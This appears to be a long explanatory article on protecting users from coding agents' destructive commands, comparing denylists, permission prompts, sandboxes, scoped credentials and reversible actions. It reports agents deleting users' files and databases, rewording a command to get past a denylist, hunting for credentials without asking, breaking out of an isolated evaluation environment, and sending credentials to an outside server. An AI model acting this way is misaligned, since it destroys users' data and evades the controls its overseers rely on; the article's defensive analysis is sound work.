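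Since May 2026, Cursor has recommended a different default, described in its *Run Modes*. This mode runs allowlisted commands immediately, puts other shell commands in a sandbox where possible, and sends the rest to a reviewer model. Users can tell the reviewer in plain English what to block, but Cursor's *permissions.json reference* describes these instructions as "steering, not enforcement". A separate protection stops the agent from deleting files automatically. Cursor's command-line tool still accepts deny rules and gives them priority over allow rules, according to Cursor's *Permissions*, which uses a rule against `rm` as an example.

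### Can an incomplete list still stop accidents?

The users who wanted the denylist back had a valid point that Chen and Lin don't address in their study. Chen and Lin assume an attacker who has read the denylist and can dictate what the agent proposes. That attacker needs only one harmful command that the list omits. An agent that deletes the wrong folder by mistake isn't looking for an omission, and will probably use the most common delete command, which the denylist would likely block.

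If an agent uses `rm` for 95 of every 100 deletions, a denylist with a single rule against `rm` would catch those 95, even though the list would count as incomplete in the study. Chen and Lin did not measure how often an agent that isn't under attack proposes a dangerous command that the list misses, which is the rate that matters for accidents.

Accidents seem to account for most of the harm so far. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents involving AI agents. Of the 89 attacks researchers demonstrated, 88 involved an adversary, but harm in real use came mostly from the agents' own decisions. Data loss was the most common result, occurring in 32 of the 72 real-use incidents. Public reports are a biased sample, but they suggest that a control aimed at accidents is worth having even if a determined attacker could defeat it.

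A denylist clearly could have prevented some of those accidents. The command that deleted Shumer's files, and that Claude Code used to erase most of a Mac in December 2025, was `rm -rf`, the first one most people would think to forbid. But a list would probably have missed the tests that apparently emptied Lemos's database. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* also counts 25 incidents in which the agent acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong folder or environment. The command in such a case may be one the user needs every day, so a rule strict enough to prevent the accident would also block the user's daily work.

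A list can also miss a forbidden command when no attacker is involved. In *Agent Bypasses Denylist*, a Cursor user reported that the agent ran a forbidden program during ordinary work because it wrote the command slightly differently from the rule. When Claude Code checks a command against a deny rule, it ignores several common additions to the command, which should catch some of these variations.

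Sometimes the rule is correct but the software doesn't apply it. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of public reports about coding agents, describes a user of Google's Gemini CLI who had fourteen deny rules. The tool showed all of them as active, but the agent still deleted a local branch twice. A settings page that shows rules as active is therefore poor evidence that they work. Codex has a command that shows which rules a given command would match, and testing the most worrying commands with it takes only a minute.

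After a command is refused, the agent may not be trying to defeat the list, but it is still trying to finish the task. The Cursor user who wanted to block `git push` expected the agent to rewrite the command, try a different approach or ask for instructions. Asking is safe, but a different approach might either avoid the harm or produce the same effect with a command that the list doesn't cover.

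#### What the refusals cost

*The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) describes a research team's rules for keeping a coding agent away from part of the team's own code. Over seven weeks, the harness refused 64 commands, about nine a week. In 54 of the 64, the agent had chained several commands on one line and only one of them touched anything protected, so the harness refused the others too. The rules caught commands even though nobody was attacking the agent, but the count doesn't show how many of the 64 would have done any harm.

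Nine refusals a week is tolerable if the agent or the user can see what went wrong. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* describes a case in Codex's desktop app where neither could. The user had authorized the deletion of specific cache folders and files, which hold temporary data, and had checked them beforehand. The app rejected the deletions with the message "blocked by policy" but didn't name the rule. Because the user had turned off approval requests, they had no way to let the deletions through.

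A rule causes less of this trouble if it covers only targets nobody would want an agent to delete. Claude Code has such a rule for `rm` commands aimed at what Anthropic calls critical paths, which presumably include the home directory. No allow rule can approve these commands in advance. The agent can still clear temporary folders without a prompt, but it can't delete a critical path under a permission the user gave for something else.

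## Do people catch dangerous commands when asked to approve them?

In principle, permission prompts cover the gaps in a denylist, because a person can recognize a dangerous command that nobody thought to list. But an agent can ask for approval dozens or hundreds of times a day, mostly for harmless commands, and people pay less attention to each request as the number grows. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that this problem, which developers call approval fatigue, appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch.

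In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, people approved about six out of every seven dangerous commands.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the prompt's text changed, so the dangerous command never ran, even if approved. Anthropic tested auto mode's reviewer model on the same commands.

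The testers stopped 143 of them (13.6%) and the reviewer stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people blocked 6 that the reviewer allowed. The other cells of the table follow by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
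| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the person and the reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The reviewer alone stopped 89.0%, so the person added about half a percentage point.

People did even worse on the 116 commands that the reviewer missed. They caught 6 of them, about 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands that the reviewer caught. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Presumably some commands were harder for anyone to recognize as dangerous. The lower catch rate makes a person less useful as a second check, which is meant to catch what the first one misses.

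These figures cover only dangerous commands, so a check that refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's article doesn't give the share of harmless prompts that the testers rejected. The company measured the reviewer's false-positive rate separately and found it was low.

Fatigue explains some of the result. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

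Even the early figure is low, though. If every tester had done as well as the early ones, the overall miss rate would have fallen only from 86% to 83%, so most of the misses can't have come from fatigue that built up during the session. Perhaps the testers already had a habit of approving from earlier work.

### Would people do better on their own projects?

The experiment probably made people look worse at catching dangerous commands than they are. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose by approving a deletion, and they may have assumed that breaking things in a test environment was acceptable. They also knew less than an owner would about which files mattered. The caption on Anthropic's chart calls them developers, although the article calls them professional testers. If they were developers, lack of skill is a less likely explanation for their poor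 results.

Other features probably made them look better. People tend to take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, although these testers may have put that care into the code. More importantly, the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while the danger in real ones is often harder to see, as it was with the clean-up that followed a link out of a test folder and into a live project.

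Planting a single command per person was fairly realistic, because dangerous commands are rare. A developer who has gone months without seeing one probably expects it even less than the testers did. But with only one command each, the 13.6% catch rate could mean that everyone catches about one in seven, or that one person in seven reads every prompt and the rest read none. If there is a careful minority, replacing their prompts with a reviewer could make them less safe. Anthropic acknowledged this when it launched auto mode, calling the mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

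The net result of these effects is unclear, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands in their own work. The ranking is more reliable, because people would have had to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands to match the reviewer.

Anthropic also has some evidence from real work. It used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, rating how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database. In auto mode, the figure was 2.4%.

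Those sessions had real stakes, but users chose their own mode, and people who approve by hand may do so because their work is riskier. Anthropic was also arguing for a new default setting. An outside group could usefully repeat both comparisons.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported earlier in 2026. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether they read the prompts. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, someone who reads every prompt and rejects only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's reviewer model for Codex approves around 99% of the requests it receives, a rate that can't be explained by boredom. The planted-command experiment is much better evidence because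 we know that every tester faced a dangerous command.

Anthropic contrasts the 97% with the 39% of plans that users reject when Claude presents them for approval. So users do push back on some requests, but a plan gives them more to object to, because it can be safe and still not be what they wanted.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time. About three quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If they do, people are more careful about irreversible actions than overall approval rates suggest, though people often overstate their own diligence.

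*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action. Of these developers, 64% said they often approved at least one kind without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was still 61%. Careful code review won't reveal a deleted database, because the deletion leaves no trace in the code.

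Wu and colleagues also found that 70% of developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after they adjusted for how much the developers used agents. Knowing about such problems probably doesn't make anyone careless, but the finding is discouraging for a company that hopes warnings in its documentation will make developers review more closely.

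### How users remove the prompts

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without an approval prompt. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Some of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports 5% for rules that allow any shell command and another 43% for rules that allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python. The second kind is nearly as permissive as the first, because a Python script can delete files and start other programs. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. In the first case, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that allows nearly anything, and in the second, about a quarter of all users did.

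Others use full-access mode, and 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in it. Anthropic also says that 62% of users have either tried this mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. That figure is less informative because it counts someone who stopped the prompts for one harmless command the same as someone who stopped them all.

OpenAI saw the same behaviour in its internal use of Codex. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with `python`. One settings file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with Codex's protections turned off. In April 2026, they also warned that frustration with prompts drives users to full-access mode. About three months later, OpenAI linked most of the GPT-5.6 deletions to that mode.

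Incident reports suggest that missing prompts do more harm than uninformative ones. *Don’t Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* lists inadequate user review as a factor in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt told the user too little to judge the action (a few reports involved both).

A tool can make this worse by treating repeated approval as a lasting preference. A user who has approved the same kind of command 30 times may trust it, or may have stopped reading the requests. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise against inferring standing permission from repeated approvals.

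People also give agents more freedom as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps versus 5% for new users.

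Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. Watching can work well when an agent spends ten minutes on the wrong approach, but it is little use against a single irreversible command, like the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

### What earlier research on warnings found

Computer users were clicking through warnings long before coding agents existed. Windows Vista made people confirm before they could install software or change key system settings. The prompts were so unpopular that Microsoft's *User Account Control*, written during work on Windows 7, discusses whether everyone just clicks "continue". Computerworld reported that a senior executive cited "click fatigue" as a reason to cut the prompts back further.

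*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) measured the decline over three weeks. Students chose, installed and ranked phone apps from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app could do. The researchers told students to reject any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record sound at any time or sell their browsing data. Students had to pass a quiz on these instructions before they began.

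At the start, students rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same style of warning rejected 55%, even though they had seen fewer than five warnings per weekday. By contrast, one practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed complained of having to click something every ten seconds.

Students began by stopping 87% of the dangerous requests, while Anthropic's testers stopped 17% early in their sessions. This gap is far larger than the decline within either experiment. The students knew exactly what to reject, the warnings named the danger in plain words, and more than a third of the warnings contained a danger. Anthropic's testers had to recognize a single dangerous command that nobody had told them to expect. The experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to any one of these differences.

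Vance and colleagues found that changing the look of the warning helped. Students who saw warnings with varying colours, symbols or animations were still rejecting 76% of the risky apps after three weeks. This works because people unconsciously compare a warning with their memory of earlier ones and pay less attention when it matches. A day without warnings also partly restored attention.

In an older experiment, only 14% of people immediately noticed that the text of a familiar dialog had changed. A follow-up found that showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed to about a third. In another study, people remembered how they had answered an earlier warning and gave the same answer to a new one, even when the risk was different. People can easily make the same mistake with a coding agent, because its approval prompts for a harmless test and a disastrous deletion can look almost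 the same.

### What would make prompts work better?

One remedy is to ask less often. In Anthropic's internal use, a sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, which would turn 50 prompts into 8. But if people then did only as well as the testers did early in their sessions, they would still approve five out of six dangerous commands, so the remaining prompts also need to be easier to judge.

People can do much better than 13.6%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people with no professional software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which were overeager. The 34 participants who had to approve or reject every action stopped 59.6% of the overeager ones. Of these participants, 22 (about 65%) stopped the assistant from permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

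Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money. The task was also easier because there were only 18 prompts, more than a third of them were for actions the user hadn't requested, and participants had already answered questions about what they would want an assistant to do. Nothing was at stake in Yan's experiment either, so the lack of real consequences can't fully explain the poor result in Anthropic's.

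Reducing the number of prompts did not improve decisions in Yan's experiment. With another 44 people, a model approved eight actions and asked the participants about the other ten, which included all the overeager ones. They stopped 53.9% of the overeager actions, slightly fewer than the group asked about every action. The session may have been too short for fatigue to develop, so fewer prompts could still help over a working day.

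A third group wrote standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They later approved 133 of the 199 overeager actions the assistant asked about. Coding agents offer ask rules too. A user may choose one for deletions because it seems like a cautious compromise, but how much it protects them depends on how they answer later, perhaps in the middle of other work.

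Prompts for shell commands are usually much less informative than Yan's. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which compares approval designs, finds that most prompts in production tools show just the raw command on a single line. Even a developer who understands the command may not know what it will do. For example, a prompt to run `setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

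A better approval prompt would describe the command's effect. In the linked-folder case, the developer would have found it hard to approve the clean-up by reflex if Claude Code had warned that it was about to delete 48,218 files from a live project. Wu and colleagues' survey offers some indirect support for giving people something concrete to inspect. Developers who examined line-by-line comparisons of code changes were less likely to approve destructive or privileged commands without close review, though they may simply be more careful people. The harness also can't always work out a command's effect before running it.

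Some tools ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step. People then make fewer decisions, with more to consider in each one, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that they think about the plans. But a sensible plan can still contain a wrong command. For example, a user could reasonably approve a plan that ends with deleting a temporary folder, the step that went wrong in the GPT-5.6 cases.

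## What does a sandbox prevent, and what does it leave exposed?

In a sandbox, the operating system blocks any part of a command that exceeds the set limits, even if nobody recognized the command as dangerous. A denylist or a permission prompt prevents damage only if the harness or the user recognizes the danger before the command runs.

A program can delete a file only through the operating system, which can therefore block all the delete commands that Chen and Lin found missing from denylists. The sandbox's limits also apply to any program that a command starts. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that Git, package installers and test runners inherit these limits when Codex runs them. So a script called `setup.py` can't delete any file that the sandbox stops `rm` from deleting.

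### Codex's default limits

Codex has three sandbox modes: read-only, a default for local work, and full access. In read-only mode, the agent can look at files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In the default mode, it can also edit files in the project folder and run ordinary commands there, but it has no network access. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the default writable area also includes temporary folders such as `/tmp`, so routine clean-up works without a prompt.

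On a Mac, Codex runs each command under Seatbelt, a part of macOS, with a profile that sets out what the command may do. Cursor uses Seatbelt too. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, by Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, explains that Cursor considered virtual machines, which imitate a whole computer with its own operating system, but found that they took too long to start and used too much memory. Seatbelt has been officially obsolete since 2016, though Chrome still depends on it.

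In February 2026, OpenAI described a Linux sandbox that used seccomp and Landlock, two features of the kernel (the core of the operating system). Seccomp blocks unsafe system calls, which are requests that programs make to the kernel, and Landlock restricts access to files. OpenAI's current documentation names bubblewrap instead of Landlock. This program gives a command its own view of the disk, in which folders outside the project can be read-only. The user gets much the same protection either way.

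Codex also makes the project's `.git` folder read-only. Git keeps its saved snapshots there, so a command that wipes the project can't wipe its history. This should also stop `git reset --hard`, because Git has to write to that folder. The drawback is that the agent can't make its own work recoverable by committing it unless it leaves the sandbox. OpenAI advises users to commit frequently. If a folder has no version control, Codex recommends read-only mode when it starts.

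The code editor Zed turns on similar limits by default for its agent's terminal. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, notes that users have to opt in to Claude Code's sandbox. According to Anthropic, that sandbox restricts shell commands, but the agent's file-editing tools and its connections to outside services still run directly on the user's machine. To restrict those too, the user has to run the whole agent inside a container or virtual machine.

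### A mistaken deletion, with and without the sandbox

Suppose Codex is working on a Linux machine in a project folder called `shop`, which is in Ana's home directory, `/home/ana`, along with her documents and photos. Codex points `$HOME` at a temporary folder to run a test, then runs `rm -rf "$HOME"` to clean up. But the variable has already gone back to its usual value, as may have happened in the GPT-5.6 deletions, so the shell replaces it with `/home/ana`. `rm` then sends the operating system requests to delete the files in that directory, one after another.

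In full-access mode, the operating system checks only whether Ana's account has permission to delete each file. Her account has permission because the files are hers, so she loses all of them.

In the default sandbox, the operating system blocks the deletion of anything in her documents or photos. `rm` reports an error for each one and continues. But the deletions in `shop` succeed, because the agent is allowed to change files there.

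| Files in `/home/ana` | Full access | Default sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, photos and other projects | Deleted | Kept |
| Working files in `shop` | Deleted | Deleted |
| Saved snapshots in `shop/.git` | Deleted | Kept |

If Ana last committed an hour ago, the sandbox reduces her loss from everything in her home directory to an hour's work. It also allows the clean-up that Codex meant to do. If `$HOME` had still referred to a folder inside `/tmp`, the same command would have succeeded without a prompt.

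The command could still do damage after it fails in the sandbox, because the agent may ask to run it again outside, which OpenAI allows if the user approves. A careful agent would notice from the error messages that it had the wrong folder. Otherwise Ana has to catch the mistake in a permission prompt, which people are bad at doing.

### What the agent can still destroy locally

An agent must be able to change a project to be useful, so work that exists only in the project folder remains at risk. This includes uncommitted code and any database stored there as a file. Codex's reviewer model checks only actions that already need approval, so an ordinary deletion inside the project folder runs without a prompt or review.

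A sandbox can be stricter about deletion than about editing. Anthropic offers a setting in Claude Cowork that lets the agent read and write files in a folder but not delete them. This setting would have protected the family photographs that Cowork deleted, although Davidov would have had to remove the temporary Office files by hand. The setting presumably wouldn't stop the agent from overwriting a good file with a bad one.

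Anthropic notes that software should work out where a link between folders leads before checking whether the agent may use it. A sandbox that did this could have stopped the clean-up that deleted 48,218 files, but only if the live files were outside the writable area, and it is unclear whether they were.

Isolation can also fail altogether. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated environment during an evaluation and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, as Prasakis notes in *SideKernel* (2026).

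### Remote systems and valid credentials

When a sandbox blocks network access, a command can't damage a database on another server because the command can't connect to it. This might have saved Lemos's production database from the agent's test run. But many tasks need a connection, and once the user allows one, the sandbox usually controls only where the traffic goes. It doesn't distinguish a request that reads one customer's record from one that deletes the whole table.

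Anthropic came to a similar conclusion after an outside researcher showed that data could leave Cowork through an address the product has to contact. The company had thought of the addresses on its permitted list as safe destinations. It now suggests treating each entry as permission for everything the agent can do at that address.

An agent's power on remote systems depends largely on its credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens it uses to log in. A narrowly scoped credential protects remote data the way a sandbox protects local files. If a database account can only read, the server will reject a deletion whether it comes from a typed command, a script or a test. Anthropic says an agent with read-only database access can be deployed far more broadly than one that can write to production. PocketOS's agent held a credential with broad permissions.

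Some work requires writing to a shared system. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes how Claude Code on the web handles this for Git. The agent runs in an isolated environment with a limited credential, and a separate program outside that environment holds the real one. When the agent tries to upload work, the program checks the request, including whether it targets the branch the user configured, and only then attaches the real credential. An agent that misread "clean up old branches" could try to delete thirty of its colleagues' branches, but the request should fail at this check, which doesn't depend on what "old" meant.

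Hiding a credential from an agent does not limit what the credential permits, though vendors often do both in the same place. Cloudflare adds credentials to an agent's requests after they leave the sandbox, so the agent never has a key to leak. But if the key belongs to an administrator and nothing checks the requests, the agent can still delete whatever an administrator can.

Separating test and production systems, as Replit now does, limits the damage further. An agent that can connect only to a test database may clear it by mistake, but someone can refill it.

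Separating the test system from production also means keeping production credentials out of the agent's reach. Anthropic describes an agent that ran into a login error and, without asking, began searching settings files and environment variables for other keys. Another of its agents tried to change the structure of a production database. If a production password is in a file on the test machine, an agent that finds it could use it to reach production. Codex lets users make particular files unreadable, and OpenAI's cloud version removes the secrets it used for setup before the agent starts work.

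An internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026 shows why this shouldn't be left to the model. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that looked routine but included sending the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, a check for user authorization would have passed. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network connections would have stopped this. The same limits would apply if an agent sent credentials out by accident.

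Scoped credentials take effort to set up, and they can't cover every job. An agent that has to repair a production database needs some access to it. A team could give the agent read-only access to find the fault and have a person run the repair, but the fix would be slower.

### What isolation costs

Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because users have to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the rest of the machine breaks the isolation. Installing a missing software package is a common example. OpenAI first released the cloud version of Codex with no network access during tasks, but users asked to choose whether to allow it, partly so that the agent could install packages they had forgotten.

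Users can limit network access to particular sites, but this may take an extra step. In the local version of Codex, turning on network access allows connections to any address unless the user also turns on a separate feature that enforces a list of allowed sites. Someone who only wanted to install one package could easily leave the network far more open than they needed.

A sandbox can also leave an agent unable to tell why a command failed. When Cursor tested its sandbox, agents would run a command, fail, and run the same command again without asking for more access. Betts and colleagues changed the harness to report which limit had caused the failure, and agents then recovered much better. Stronger isolation can also make a product less reliable. Anthropic originally ran all of Cowork in a virtual machine, and whenever the machine failed to start, the product was unusable. The company later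 moved the agent out of the virtual machine and kept only the code that the agent runs inside it.

In return, users get fewer prompts. Cursor found that sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, while Anthropic's sandbox cut prompts by 84%. These figures probably depend on how often each tool asked for permission before sandboxing, so they don't show that Anthropic's sandbox is twice as good. Neither company has published figures on how many accidents its sandbox prevents.

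Even with a sandbox, an agent can still interrupt the user too often. In an OpenAI snapshot, about 7% of actions needed to leave the sandbox, so an agent that took 500 actions would ask for approval 36 times. According to Trębacz and colleagues, these requests are often for mundane network calls or simple Python scripts. The interruptions push some users into full-access mode.

### How many people use one?

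There is no good overall figure for sandbox use. Betts and colleagues reported in February 2026 that a third of Cursor requests on supported systems ran in the sandbox. That share has probably grown, because Cursor has recommended a mode with sandboxing since May.

Prasakis surveyed 68 people who use coding agents. Of these, 26 (38%) were using an isolated environment, 7 (10%) had stopped, and 35 (51%) had never used one. Prasakis recruited people through a professional network, a startup community and university groups, and calls the survey informal. A third of the respondents worked in security, so they may be more cautious than most developers.

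However, the survey may have missed people who had a sandbox but didn't think of it as one. Seven of the 35 who said they had never used isolation also said that their agent's built-in sandboxing was sufficient. Counting them as users would raise the share of users from 38% to 49%.

Six of the seven people who had stopped using a sandbox said that the security benefit wasn't worth the effort. Current and former users complained most often about getting network connections to work and setting up their tools and logins again, and next most often about sharing files with the sandbox. Among those who had never used one, 60% had never considered it, and only 11% had looked into it and found it too difficult. With so few respondents this is weak evidence, but it suggests that turning the sandbox on by default would protect more people than making it easier to install.

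A default helps only while users leave it on, and many don't. Still, some full-access sessions may be safer than they sound because they run inside a container. Anthropic publishes a container setup designed for agents that run without permission prompts, and OpenAI suggests full access inside a container when the container is meant to provide the isolation. Full access is much more dangerous when the agent runs directly on a laptop that holds the only copy of someone's files.

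OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends that users with too many interruptions adjust the sandbox boundary, for example by making one more scratch folder writable. If Ana's agent keeps asking to write to `/home/ana/scratch`, she can allow that folder and risk only what is in it. Switching to full access would also stop the prompts, but then a mistaken `rm -rf` could again delete her photos.

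## Can actions be made reversible instead of being forbidden?

A sandbox can't protect the things an agent has to change to do its job, such as the files in Ana's `shop` folder. Developers can make mistakes with these things easy to repair instead of trying to prevent every one. If Ana can restore a deleted file in ten seconds, she loses ten seconds when a check wrongly allows the deletion. Developers can then reserve permission prompts and reviewer models for actions that nobody can undo.

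The idea of reversible actions is older than language-model agents. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) explains that in classical planning, which searches for sequences of actions that reach a goal, an action is reversible if some later sequence restores the starting state. Reinforcement learning researchers have also studied reversibility, and *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) describes two examples. Krakovna and colleagues (2019) penalized an agent for making states unreachable, an approach called relative reachability. An agent that broke a vase would be penalized because nothing it did later could make the vase intact again. Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) had a model learn reversibility from the order of events. If the model often sees an intact vase before a broken one, but never the reverse, breaking a vase is probably irreversible.

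### Four classes of action

For language-model agents, several groups have instead sorted the agent's tools into classes in advance. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses four classes. The paper studies users who change their minds halfway through a task, but a mistaken action raises the same question of what it takes to restore the earlier state.

- An idempotent action, in their terminology, doesn't change the world. An agent that answers "what's on my calendar tomorrow?" only has to read.
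- A reversible action has an exact inverse. If the user asks for a new folder, deleting the empty folder undoes it.
- A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a follow-up can leave things in an acceptable state. The agent can cancel a train ticket it has booked, for a fee.
- An irreversible action has no follow-up that would help, or only one that costs too much. Running `rm` on the only copy of a photo is an example.

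The first name is confusing, because "idempotent" usually describes an action that has the same result whether someone does it once or twice. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) points out that deletion is idempotent in this sense. Deleting a file a second time does no further damage, but the file is still gone.

Zhai and colleagues define the reversibility ratio ρ as the share of the agent's available tools that are idempotent or reversible. They state that in a run of *n* actions, the expected number of compensable or irreversible ones is at least (1 − ρ)*n*. For 50 actions and a ratio of 0.9, that is at least 5.

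So 45 of the 50 actions would be easy to undo. If the agent got one action in fifty wrong, of either kind, it would make about one mistake per task, but a mistake that is hard to undo only about once in ten tasks. A check on the five hard-to-undo actions would cover all of those mistakes.

This bound can fail because ρ counts the tools an agent has, not the calls it makes. Suppose an agent has ten tools, one of which sends email, so its ratio is 0.9. If it reads 49 files and sends one email, it takes one costly action, not the five that ρ implies. If it sends 20 emails, it takes 20 costly actions. Zhai and colleagues give no separate proof of the bound, which holds only if the agent uses its costly tools at least in proportion to their share of its tools.

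Zhai and colleagues gave agents office tasks with simulated tools. Partway through, the user asked for something that contradicted what the agent had just done. One method undid the work back to the first conflict and planned again from there. A model scored its results at 3.70 out of 5 when every tool was idempotent or reversible, and at 2.92 when only a quarter were. Scores for agents that knew about the change from the start also fell, from 3.89 to 3.36, so part of the drop reflects harder tasks. Zhai and colleagues conclude that once the agent has acted, a better model can't avoid these losses and only better tools can reduce them.

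### Who can undo it, and who has seen it?

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use a similar scale with five classes and suggest a policy for each:

| Class | Closest class in Zhai and colleagues | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Idempotent | Read a file | Act |
| R1, restorable | Reversible | Edit a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify the user |
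| R2, compensable | Compensable | Book a ticket that has a cancellation fee | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | None | Revoke a colleague's access | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Irreversible | Delete the only copy of a file | Never act without explicit permission |

They call an action restorable only if there is a full record of the previous state, whoever took the action already has the authority to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. Under the second condition, a nightly backup that only an administrator can restore would not make a deletion restorable for an ordinary user's agent.

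The third condition leads to a disagreement about email. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the sender can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi call it irreversible because the recipient may have read it, and Kovalenko and Redchych classify it the same way. The stricter view seems better for deciding what an agent may do alone, because a correction can fix a wrong meeting time but does little about a salary list sent to the wrong person.

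Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. They put 333 tools in R0 and 31 in R1, which gives a reversibility ratio of 0.68. By the formula above, a run of 50 actions would include about 16 outside R0 and R1, rather than 5. Of the 203 tools that change anything, 115 are in R4.

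Those classes, however, are AI-assisted drafts, and each is based on the worst a tool can do. When Sufi reviewed a sample, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, 67 were less reversible than the draft and 6 were more reversible. Sufi mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed, so the review doesn't establish which set is right, but it does suggest that reversibility is hard to judge from a tool's description.

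### How developers make actions reversible

Version control can restore committed files. For everything else, a harness can take a snapshot before each risky change, as Claude Code does before the agent edits a file. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a design in which the model runs in one process and a separate process checks and carries out its actions. Before the second process overwrites or deletes a file or changes a configuration, a component called Chronicle copies the file's contents and metadata. It links the copy to the action that triggered it, and the user can restore the earlier version with a rollback command. The model has no access to the snapshots, so it can't damage them along with the project.

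Chronicle keeps 100 snapshots by default, for up to 30 days. An agent that makes several hundred edits in a day could therefore push out the copy a user needs before the user notices a problem. Fokou acknowledges that the system doesn't inspect what a script will do before running it, so it presumably can't identify which files to copy beforehand. The published tests measure how many harmful actions the system blocks, but not how often Chronicle restores lost work.

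Delayed deletion works without anyone having to predict which deletions will do damage. A delete command hides the data or moves it to a holding area, and a scheduled job removes it permanently some days later. Git servers often give deleted branches a grace period, which has much the same effect. Trofimov and Novikov describe a related technique for other actions, the expiring hold, in which an agent makes a provisional booking that lapses unless someone confirms it.

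Delayed deletion may not work when the agent is deleting files to free disk space. Moving them to a holding area on the same disk frees no space, so the agent may empty the holding area too. The delay protects the user only if the agent lacks permission to empty the holding area early.

Backups have the same requirement, since an agent can destroy a copy along with the original, as happened with the 48,000 deleted files. It is safer to let the agent's account add backups but not alter or delete existing ones. The harness should also confirm that a copy exists before it allows the risky step. Waghmare and Sufi's design follows this rule by returning the action to its original class if the copy fails. When this happened in their tests, the edit didn't go ahead.

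Copies don't help with a booking or a payment on someone else's system. In 1987, the database researchers Garcia-Molina and Salem described a technique for these cases called a saga, which pairs each step of a long job with a compensating step. If the fourth step fails, the software runs the compensating steps for the third, second and first, in that order.

Trofimov and Novikov give an example of this falling short. An agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel to save time. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel but can't get a refund for the flight. If it had checked both prices before booking, it would have found the problem while it was still free to fix.

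### When the undo step does the damage

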